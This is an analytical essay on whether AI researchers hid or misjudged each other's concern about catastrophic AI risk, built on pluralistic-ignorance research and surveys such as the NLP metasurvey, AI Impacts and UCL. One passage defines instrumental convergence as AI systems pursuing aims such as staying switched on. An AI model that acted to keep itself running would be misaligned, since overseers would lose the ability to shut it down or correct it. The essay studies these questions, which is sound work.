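# Self-censorship and pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers about catastrophic risk

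## What self-censorship and pluralistic ignorance are

Self-censorship means withholding or softening one's view for fear of the consequences of stating it. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most other members believe, usually because they infer it from public behaviour. Both ideas bear on whether artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have worried about a catastrophe more than they have let on. Suppose a researcher thinks AI might cause a catastrophe but says nothing because she expects to look foolish. Her colleagues say nothing either, so she concludes that they are not worried. If most of them are as worried as she is and have reasoned the same way, the group is in a state of pluralistic ignorance. But they may be silent because they are not worried, in which case she is right.

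In this debate, catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The informal term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Many of the researchers work at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments learn what researchers think partly through scientific assessments, which are reports in which a panel of experts summarises the state of knowledge and how far experts agree. A panel that relies on public statements will miss any views that researchers were unwilling to state publicly.

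### Holding back and misjudging others

A private belief is what a researcher thinks about a risk. A public statement is what she says about it under her own name, in a paper, a talk or an interview. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, such as "most people in my lab think this is science fiction".

Self-censorship means not saying publicly what one privately believes. The economist Timur Kuran studied a stronger form, preference falsification, in which a person under social pressure publicly states a view she does not hold. A researcher who is worried about catastrophic risk censors herself if she stays quiet during a panel discussion, and falsifies her preferences if she tells the audience that the danger is imaginary. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes the trade-off that economists see behind such choices. People want to express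 what they think and also to protect their reputation, so they look for a signal strong enough to express their view but weak enough not to endanger their reputation.

Pluralistic ignorance concerns second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. The term applies only when the members of a group share the same error about each other's views, not when one person misjudges her colleagues. Miller describes such a group as confidently wrong about what its members believe, rather than unsure.

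Self-censorship and pluralistic ignorance can each exist without the other. People can censor themselves even when they judge their colleagues' views correctly. A worried researcher in a lab full of sceptics may know that she is outnumbered and keep quiet for that reason. Or everyone at a company may know that everyone else is worried, and still say nothing outside the company because the employer would object.

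The reverse happens when the most visible members of a group are not typical of it. Miller describes a 1972 study of Vassar College by Charles Korte, in which students overestimated how liberal their fellow students were. Korte attributed this to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and staff. Similarly, prison guards and inmates each thought their own group was more hardline than it was, because the hardliners had appointed themselves spokesmen. This could happen without the quieter students and guards concealing their views. AI researchers could overestimate or underestimate their colleagues' concern about catastrophic risk, depending on whether journalists mostly quote the most alarmed researchers or the most dismissive.

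Opinion on climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* reports that in a nationally representative American survey from 2022, about two-thirds to four-fifths of people supported major climate policies, but respondents guessed on average that well under half did. Miller attributes much of the public's underestimate of climate concern to disproportionate media attention to deniers.

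Self-censorship and pluralistic ignorance can also reinforce each other. The German public-opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described this process in 1974 and called it the spiral of silence. A vocal minority looks like the majority. Members of the actual majority think they are outnumbered and, fearing isolation, go quiet or conform, which makes the minority look even larger. Miller points out that meeting more people then no longer corrects the error, because the people one meets are now behaving like the vocal minority. Noelle-Neumann thought a spiral could last only for a limited time. Threshold models, in which each person speaks once enough others have spoken, offer one explanation of how it ends.

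### Where the idea comes from

As Miller notes, the term "pluralistic ignorance" comes from *Students' Attitudes*, a 1931 book that the psychologist Floyd Allport wrote with his student Daniel Katz. Many writers trace it to Allport's 1924 textbook, which instead used the phrase "illusion of universality of opinions". The 1931 book reported a 1926 survey in which students at Syracuse University had two hours to answer an anonymous questionnaire about college life. Katz and Allport argued that people back up their own opinions by believing that most of their group shares them, and that this works best when they know least about what the others really feel.

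Miller presents the findings on student fraternities as a clear case. Most white members said privately that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out, and those in favour of admission wrongly believed they were outnumbered. The evidence in the book's summary chapter is less clear. No more than 5 per cent of students were willing to admit Black students to close social relationships. Many who excluded others blamed group opinion and the fraternity's reputation, but Katz and Allport raised the possibility that these students were rationalising, and projecting their own prejudice onto the group. They called their interpretations "still somewhat hypothetical". The same doubt applies to any profession in which people say they kept quiet because their colleagues would not have tolerated their speaking up, since that explanation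 may be accurate or may be an excuse.

In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published a cleaner test, in four studies of Princeton students' attitudes to drinking. Alcohol was central to social life on campus, and they suspected that many students had private misgivings. Wardwell (1999), in *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation*, described the design in detail. The first study asked students how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits of Princeton students, and how comfortable the average undergraduate felt. Students rated themselves as markedly less comfortable than the average student. Their own answers made up the average, so they could not all have been right about it. They also overestimated how uniform the others' comfort was. The second study varied the order of the questions and asked about the student's friends instead of the average student,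 and the gap remained.

In the other two studies, Prentice and Miller examined consequences. They questioned second-year students in September and again about eight weeks later. Over that time the men's private attitudes, but not the women's, moved towards the norm they had wrongly attributed to everyone else. The last study concerned a new ban on beer kegs. Students thought that the average student disliked the ban more than they did. Those who felt that their views differed from the average in this way were less willing to collect signatures or spend time on a protest, and less inclined to attend reunions or donate money later.

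Other researchers have found the same pattern with different questions. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarises a 1986 survey by Perkins and Berkowitz. Almost two-thirds of students chose a moderate statement about drinking as their own view, and fewer than 20 per cent chose one of the two more permissive ones. Yet over 60 per cent picked a permissive statement as the general campus attitude. Schroeder and Prentice also tested whether correcting this error changes behaviour. New Princeton students attended a discussion either about how students misperceive each other's comfort with drinking or about making responsible individual decisions. Four to six months later, students from the first kind of discussion reported drinking significantly less than those from the second. This is better evidence of cause than a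 survey can give, though it relies on students' reports of their own drinking.

Corporate boards offer a closer comparison to technical judgement about a new technology than student drinking does. According to Simply Psychology, Westphal and Bednar found in 2005 that directors of struggling firms privately doubted the strategy but assumed that their fellow directors were confident in it, and the firms stuck with failing strategies for longer.

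### Why people misread a silence they share

Miller gives two reasons why people who hide their own worry still take other people's calm at face value. First, people overestimate how much of their inner state shows, so a worried person thinks she looks more worried than the others do. Second, even when she sees that everyone is behaving alike, she may attribute her own behaviour to fear of embarrassment and theirs to a lack of concern.

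Miller and Cathy McFarland tested this with an almost incomprehensible text. Participants read it alone, and the experimenter told them they could come and find her if they had serious trouble understanding it. None did, but on average they guessed that 37 per cent of other people would seek help. In a second experiment, which Wardwell also describes, people read the text in groups of three to eight, and only some groups were told they could ask for help. Again nobody asked. Participants who could have asked rated their own understanding lower, relative to the rest of their group, than participants without that option did. The group's silence misled people more when speaking up had seemed possible. If this result carries over to AI researchers, they will read more into their colleagues' silence when they believe those colleagues were free to talk than when they know that a contract or a manager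 kept them from talking.

### The false consensus effect

People also tend to overestimate how much others share their beliefs, which is called the false consensus effect. A worried researcher may think that any sensible colleague must be worried too, while an unworried one may think that nobody serious believes in such dangers. Simply Psychology calls this effect the mirror image of pluralistic ignorance, but the two can occur together under Miller's definitions. Miller defines pluralistic ignorance as a difference between a group's average belief and its members' average estimate of that belief, and false consensus as a correlation between a person's own belief and their estimate of what others believe.

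Suppose five researchers put their p(doom) at 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18 per cent, and their guesses at the group's average are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 per cent respectively. The true average is 10 per cent and the average guess is 4 per cent, so the group underestimates its own concern, even though the more worried researchers guess higher. Finding in a survey that worried people attribute worry to others therefore does not rule out pluralistic ignorance.

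According to Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, comparing averages works only if the sample represents the whole group. If worried researchers are more likely to answer a survey about AI risk, the measured average worry will be too high, and a gap can appear where none exists.

### What public silence can mean

A researcher who has said nothing in public about catastrophic risk may be hiding her concern because she thinks voicing it would do her too much harm.

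She may instead have softened her wording, writing "long-term societal impacts" where she would say "extinction" to a friend. People who try to signal disapproval without giving offence tend to overestimate how clear they have been. Miller cites a study in which managers overestimated the clarity of their negative feedback but not of their positive feedback. A researcher who hints carefully at her concern may thus believe that she has spoken out when her readers have noticed nothing.

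Some people avoid working out what they think about the dangers of their own job, because doing so is unpleasant and easy to put off. Katz and Allport distinguished candour, the willingness to state one's attitudes truthfully, from insight, the ability to do so. A researcher who hides her concern lacks candour, while one who avoids the question lacks insight. Promising anonymity does little to draw an answer from the second researcher, because she has no settled view to disclose.

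Some researchers who stay silent about catastrophic risk are simply not concerned. They have looked at the arguments and found them weak, or they think other problems matter more, so they have nothing to withhold. We have no reason to treat this as the least likely explanation for their silence. As Miller stresses, people are generally very good at estimating how common beliefs are among their peers. Pluralistic ignorance is an exception, so a colleague who takes silence for lack of concern will often be right.

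People who hide a view can later stop holding it. The Princeton men moved toward the attitude they had wrongly attributed to their peers. In a 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley let what looked like smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported it, against 38 per cent in groups of three. The people in groups had watched each other for signs of alarm, and each took the others' calm to mean that there was no danger. A researcher surrounded by calm colleagues might start by hiding her worry and later lose it without hearing any new argument.

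### Evidence that can tell these apart

Private records made at the time are the best evidence about a particular person. Hindsight cannot alter a dated email or diary entry, and comparing it with what the writer said in public that same month can show directly whether she held back. But Katz and Allport warned in their foreword against treating what a student confides to a roommate as his real opinion and what he tells a professor as pure fiction, since both are part of how he thinks and acts. Private records also tend to surface because somebody chose to release them or a court demanded them, so they are weak evidence of how common a view was.

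Anonymous surveys are weaker evidence than such records about any one person, because nobody can match her answers to her public statements. But measuring pluralistic ignorance requires surveys, because no collection of emails can establish a profession's average belief or its members' average guess of that belief. Survey results can be skewed by who chooses to answer, and respondents may misjudge their own beliefs. Katz and Allport cautioned that even an anonymous answer may protect the respondent's self-esteem. Sargent and Newman, in a 2021 review cited by Simply Psychology, add that most evidence for pluralistic ignorance comes from surveys taken at a single point in time. These surveys show a gap between what people report believing and what they think others believe, but part of it may come from poor guessing or from respondents presenting themselves favourably.

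Testimony from colleagues is weaker evidence. Someone who says "Everyone in the lab was privately terrified" is stating a belief about what other people believed, and in pluralistic ignorance those are the beliefs people get wrong. A colleague who reports a particular conversation, with a date and something close to the words, deserves more trust than one who describes the general mood.

A person's later account of their own past views is the weakest of the four. Memory can be wrong, and present interests may distort it. Someone now known for warning about AI has a reason to remember worrying early, while a person still employed at a frontier AI company has a reason to remember being calm. But such an account is often the only evidence of motive, because few people write down at the time why they are keeping quiet. It is much more credible when a dated message or an unpublished draft supports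 it.

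## What surveys show about researchers' views and their guesses about colleagues

To detect pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers, a survey must ask both what they think about a risk and what they believe their colleagues think. In 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey asked both questions of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. On average, respondents guessed almost exactly how many of their colleagues considered an AI catastrophe plausible. Larger surveys have since asked AI researchers in general about extinction and other harms. These surveys provide more information about private beliefs, but critics and organisers disagree about how to word the questions and how far to trust the answers.

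### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, looked for false beliefs that natural language processing (NLP) researchers held about their own field. They pointed out that researchers learn about each other's opinions from talks, conferences and social media, all of which amplify prominent and controversial voices. They targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. By their count, 6,323 people qualified. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The results cover only the 327 who belonged to the target group, about 5 per cent of it.

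Respondents read 32 statements and chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". The scale had no neutral point, because Michael and colleagues wanted people to decide which way they leaned. Anyone who could not decide could call the question ill-posed, say that they knew too little or decline to answer, and the percentages exclude those responses. At the end of each section, respondents predicted what share of the target group would agree, weakly or fully, with each statement, choosing from five bands: 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 or 80–100 per cent. The average prediction counts each answer as the midpoint of its band, so "20–40 per cent" counts as 30 per cent.

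Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could this century cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The average prediction was 37 per cent, according to the version of the study in the ACL's 2023 proceedings (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023). Predictions were also accurate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey deliberately left this term undefined, but it usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The table compares predicted and actual agreement on these and some other statements.

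| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
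| Future NLP research will be good for the world overall | 71% | 87% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |

By Miller's definition, which compares averages, the survey found no pluralistic ignorance on catastrophe or on the importance of AGI. It did find a gap on scaling, which shows that its method could detect one. Respondents expected nearly half of their colleagues to believe that more data and computing power would be enough, but only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that the popular discussion of large models did not reflect the views of the field. A vocal minority could create a false impression of those views, much as conspicuous liberals did at Vassar, without anyone else hiding their opinion.

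The other large gaps do not consistently suggest that researchers were hiding their fears. Respondents underestimated how many colleagues thought AI might transform society, which could mean some researchers kept quiet about how high they thought the stakes were. But they also underestimated how many colleagues expected NLP research to do good. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that pessimists may have had too large a share of the public discussion.

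### How much the accurate guesses prove

An average prediction can be accurate even when the individual predictions are not. Suppose 55 per cent of respondents had chosen the 0–20 band for the catastrophe statement and 45 per cent had chosen the 60–80 band. The average prediction would still be 37 per cent, though nobody had picked the band containing the true answer. Individual predictions in the metasurvey were poor. Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by how confident they felt about their predictions, and the average error across all statements ranged from 18.5 percentage points in the best group to 20.9 in the group that felt completely confident, which did worst.

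Wrong guesses about colleagues' views can keep researchers quiet even when the errors cancel out on average and so do not amount to pluralistic ignorance. A worried researcher who wrongly thinks that only a tenth of her colleagues share her concern will feel isolated, even if another researcher overestimates how many do.

People who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle. Average predictions in the survey ranged only from 35 to 73 per cent, while actual agreement ranged from 17 to 89 per cent. Guessing near the middle may explain part of the gap on scaling. It would also have produced a fairly accurate answer on the importance of AGI, where the field split almost evenly, so the close match there is weak evidence that researchers knew each other's views. It explains the catastrophe result less well, because the average prediction for that statement was among the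 lowest in the survey, so respondents must have had some sense that most of their colleagues would disagree.

The comparison also assumes that the 327 respondents resembled the 6,323 people whose views they were predicting. But 58 per cent of respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35 per cent of ACL members, and 8 per cent lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26 per cent. Thirty-seven per cent had heard about the survey on Twitter. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, then fewer than 36 per cent of the field thought a catastrophe plausible, and respondents were overestimating their colleagues' concern.

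Many respondents complained about the catastrophe statement. Some considered "all-out nuclear war" far too strong and would have agreed to something milder, so Michael and colleagues conclude that the 36 per cent who agreed understates how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, since people choose their training data, design and use. Respondents could also call a catastrophe plausible without thinking it likely, and 23 per cent thought both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP research would be good for the world in future.

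These results describe NLP researchers, one branch of AI, in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November and the open letters of 2023 that warned about advanced AI. They are poor evidence of what AI researchers believe about each other now. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research. Fifty-five per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This shows that many researchers thought little of other people's reasons for worrying, but not how many of their own colleagues they believed to be worried.

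### What researchers say anonymously

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys on how likely researchers think an AI catastrophe is. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would one day exist. Respondents then divided a total probability of 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent.

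Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent for future AI advances causing this, 5 per cent for their causing it within the next 100 years, and 10 per cent for human inability to control advanced AI causing it. The mean for the first question was 16.2 per cent, far above the median, because some researchers gave very high numbers.

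The median probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the anonymous surveys, the share giving such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, even though public debate about extinction grew much louder in between. The debate may have grown because people became more willing to say what they already thought, or because the same few worried people found a larger audience. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and, in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, promised the results soon.

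Other surveys that asked for probabilities produced lower but not negligible estimates. Grace and colleagues report that a 2019 survey of 524 researchers from two of the same conferences found a median of 2 per cent for extremely bad outcomes. They also cite a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 0.38 per cent.

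Surveys that ask whether people agree with a statement give a different impression. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. About 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 42 per cent thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. The first two figures add up to about 121 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, because a risk can deserve researchers' concern even if people generally overstate it.

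Many of the 78 per cent of respondents who want researchers to be concerned would have felt little alarm themselves. The figure therefore doesn't show that most of the field was privately alarmed, and these respondents' silence may not have been self-censorship.

Field argues that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also had participants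 read short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article. Their opinions hardly changed. If they had simply never met the arguments, one might have expected a larger change, although a brief excerpt is a weak test.

### Why a 5 per cent risk and a 3 per cent worry are compatible

A University College London (UCL) survey seems at first to contradict AI Impacts' findings. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed responses from 4,260 researchers, collected in June and July 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1).

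AI Impacts' 5 per cent is the median probability that researchers gave for AI causing human extinction, while UCL's 3.4 per cent is the share of respondents who named extinction as their main worry. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance that AI will one day cause extinction may well name misinformation as her main worry if she is almost certain that AI-made misinformation will damage elections within five years. If every researcher were like her, the median risk of extinction would be 5 per cent and nobody would name it as their main worry.

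In the same survey that produced the 5 per cent medians, AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents to rate eleven scenarios. Of those, 86 per cent thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.

The figure also depends on how UCL sorted the answers. It used 51 categories, so even the most common worry accounted for only about a tenth. "Alignment and control", or keeping AI in line with human values (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) were all counted separately from existential risk. The four add up to 10.4 per cent, though the true share is probably lower because one answer could count in up to three categories. Not all of these people will have had a catastrophe in mind, but some of those who named malicious use may have been thinking of engineered viruses or weapons.

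O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence, and that a few powerful voices have distorted the public debate. Their question supports a narrower conclusion, that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. It does not measure how probable the other 96.6 per cent think extinction is. They also found that 87 per cent said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 per cent said the risks were greater, which is stronger evidence of sincere optimism.

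The surveys are still in some tension. We might expect someone who really believed in a 5 per cent chance of human extinction to worry about it more than about job losses, because the harm would be so much greater. Perhaps people worry most about what is near and likely, even when the expected harm from something more remote is greater. Or perhaps many respondents to the AI Impacts survey had never formed a view on extinction and wrote down a small round number because they were asked for one. If so, the 5 per cent figure is weak evidence of what they privately believe.

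### Disputes over the wording

Critics of AI Impacts have focused on that possibility. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

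Dietterich's objection applies to the question about extremely bad outcomes, in which respondents were told to assume high-level machine intelligence. The three direct questions about extinction did not state that assumption, and their medians were as high or higher. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says she asks about extinction because people have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about it, and a survey can show whether that is true. In the FAQ, she also points out that half of respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

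But AI Impacts' results partly support the critics. The median estimate was 10 per cent for extinction through loss of control, but 5 per cent for extinction through AI advances of any kind. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because loss of control is only one way AI might cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine. Wording had a much larger effect on answers about timing. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but they gave the automation of every occupation the same chance only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

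Grace and colleagues cite a still more extreme case from the Forecasting Research Institute, in which college graduates gave estimates of the risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower after they saw examples of rare events, such as the odds of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers mean something tiny when they write 5 per cent. She argues that a person whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0 or 1, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. This is a good answer to the objection that respondents rounded badly, but it is less convincing against the objection that many had no estimate to round. If they invented a number on the spot, their answers don't show a belief they had been withholding from colleagues.

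Grace concedes that "extremely bad" is vague. Some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and she warns that describing the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that most respondents would not dismiss the possibility of a disaster on that scale, but the surveys are a much less reliable measure of how probable researchers think it is.

### Disputes over funding and non-response

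Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American reported complaints about its links to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI catastrophe one of its main causes. Some researchers suspected that these links had influenced the choice of questions. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. Her team has also published the questions and anonymised data, which lets critics check for manipulation. This only partly answers the complaint, because a funder's interests may influence which subjects a survey covers even if nobody tampers with the answers.

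Field's survey has a more direct problem of this kind. An AI safety fellowship programme supported the work, and most of the safety researchers in the sample, who made up about 9 per cent of respondents, came from that programme. However, the academics agreed at least as firmly as the full sample that researchers should be concerned, so the headline result does not depend on the safety researchers.

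The larger dispute concerns non-respondents. Only 15 per cent of those whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and 58 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent. Among everyone contacted, the share with that view could range from about 9 per cent, if every non-respondent would have given a lower figure, to about 94 per cent, if every non-respondent would have given at least 5 per cent. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone cannot rule them out. How well the 58 per cent figure represents everyone contacted depends on whether respondents' views differed from those of non-respondents.

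*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such differences can be. People who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' extinction question before the event. Their median answer was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. Self-selection explains only part of the difference, because the audience were not AI researchers and answered more than two years after the researchers did.

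AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting mainly researchers who were already worried. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10 per cent said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate was still 5 per cent. This is the best evidence that committed worriers did not produce the headline figure, but it is also another reason to doubt that the figure reflects a considered belief.

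Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her own invitation because she generally does not answer requests for work from strangers. That is not evidence of her views on extinction, but she suspected that such habits left the survey with too many junior researchers. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

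The UCL survey is more vulnerable to non-response bias than AI Impacts' survey. O’Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, offered no payment and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those invited, and Grace cites this lower rate in her criticism of the study. She also objects that the team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. O’Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, and they acknowledge that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Grace's complaint that the choice of population was not transparent seems too harsh, because they explain that they drew names at random from people who had written AI papers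 on a public preprint server. With more than 4,000 answers, chance can hardly have distorted the 3.4 per cent figure, but it could still be biased if worried or unworried researchers were less inclined to reply.

### What anonymous answers reveal about public silence

Anonymous surveys can refute the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about catastrophe. They can also put an upper limit on how much self-censorship there could have been, since people cannot hide a concern they do not have. In the NLP metasurvey, 64 per cent of those who took a side disagreed that an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible. If they answered honestly, we do not need fear to explain why they issued no public warnings about it. The same is true of many of the 43 per cent in Field's sample who considered the risks overstated.

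For the remaining researchers, the surveys show what they think but not why they have stayed silent. None of the results above comes from a question about whether respondents had held back, and none compares anonymous answers with public statements. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and has never mentioned it may be afraid of ridicule, or she may work on medical imaging, have no particular expertise in the subject and never have had occasion to bring it up. Evidence of self-censorship would have to show that she wanted to speak and decided against it because of the possible consequences for her.

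A promise of anonymity may also fail to reassure the people with the most to lose. An employee invited at her work address by an organisation that offers to pay her might wonder who could trace her reply. If such people answer cautiously or not at all, surveys will understate private concern. List experiments and other indirect techniques address this problem by keeping any single answer from revealing the respondent's opinion.

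All these samples consist mainly of academics. Universities and research organisations employed 77 per cent of UCL's respondents, while 73 per cent of the NLP respondents and 66 per cent of Field's worked in academia. Staff at frontier AI companies can have made up only a small part of any sample. They may have the closest view of new systems and contracts that limit what they can say. The surveys are therefore least informative about these staff, whose silence would be hardest to interpret. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this to get worse as more AI research moves into companies, whose interests are likely to encourage secrecy.

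## Fear of seeming unscientific

Several researchers have said that their colleagues stayed publicly silent about catastrophic risk because, for years, anyone who talked about human-level AI or its dangers risked looking like a crank. The stigma was real, and a few researchers described it at the time. There is much weaker evidence that it hid widespread concern, because many of those who stayed silent or dismissed the danger seem not to have been worried.

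### Why the subject was suspect

AI research began with the goal of building a mind. Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) describes how researchers came to question that goal. During several "AI winters", results fell short of what people had promised and funding shrank. Academics and their funders came to dislike the term "AI", and researchers moved to narrower problems, such as vision and speech, whose solutions would be useful even if nobody ever built a general intelligence. They were absorbed in technical difficulties, and questions about what would happen if the field succeeded seemed remote or even silly to them.

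The failures also gave researchers reason to distrust bold predictions within their own field. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), quotes a 2013 post by Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who complained that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. A colleague who predicted human-level AI, even as a warning, could seem to be risking a fifth collapse. Some distrust was reasonable, since AI scientists' record of predicting progress was "mixed at best", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

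People outside the field took up the subject that researchers had dropped. In the 1990s, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Most of his readers then were transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from their biological limits. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the topic had traditionally belonged to cranks, popular media and science fiction. He thought this explained much of the lack of serious work, because academics did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things".

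Even researchers who openly wanted to build human-level AI chose their words to avoid seeming unscientific. New Savanna's *A note on AGI as concept* (2022) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on a book he was co-editing in about 2002. Goertzel knew its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", which is now the standard term.

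### What a researcher stood to lose

Academic researchers depend on their peers to accept their papers, fund their work and hire them. These peers cannot test claims about superintelligence by experiment, because no such system exists, so they may judge the person making the claims instead. If they associate the subject with novelists and enthusiasts, they may see talking about it as a sign of poor judgement and start to doubt the researcher's other work.

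A warning could hurt a researcher's reputation more than an optimistic prediction could. To take it seriously, colleagues had to accept that human-level AI was possible and that their own research might help cause a disaster. They could also see it as a threat to everyone's funding. Each worried scientist who avoided the subject left more of the discussion to people with no scientific reputation to protect, which made the next scientist to raise it look even odder. This resembles Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence, although the process here requires only a few worried people, not a majority.

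Researchers' accounts provide better evidence of lost respect than of rejected papers or lost jobs. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he was "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". He explained that since 2006 he had taken seriously the idea that superhuman AI might transform the world within 20 or 30 years. He promised to state facts and offer few opinions, adding only that he was not among the great optimists. Alexander quotes the passage as evidence that serious researchers were concerned. It is also direct evidence that an established professor expected disapproval. It less clearly shows self-censorship, because Davison also said that the implications were hard even to start thinking about.

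In *Diary of a Doomer*, David Krueger, now a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, recalls joining Montreal's deep-learning group as a master's student in 2013. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, he answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy. He says virtually everyone he spoke to about the danger in those early years openly mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

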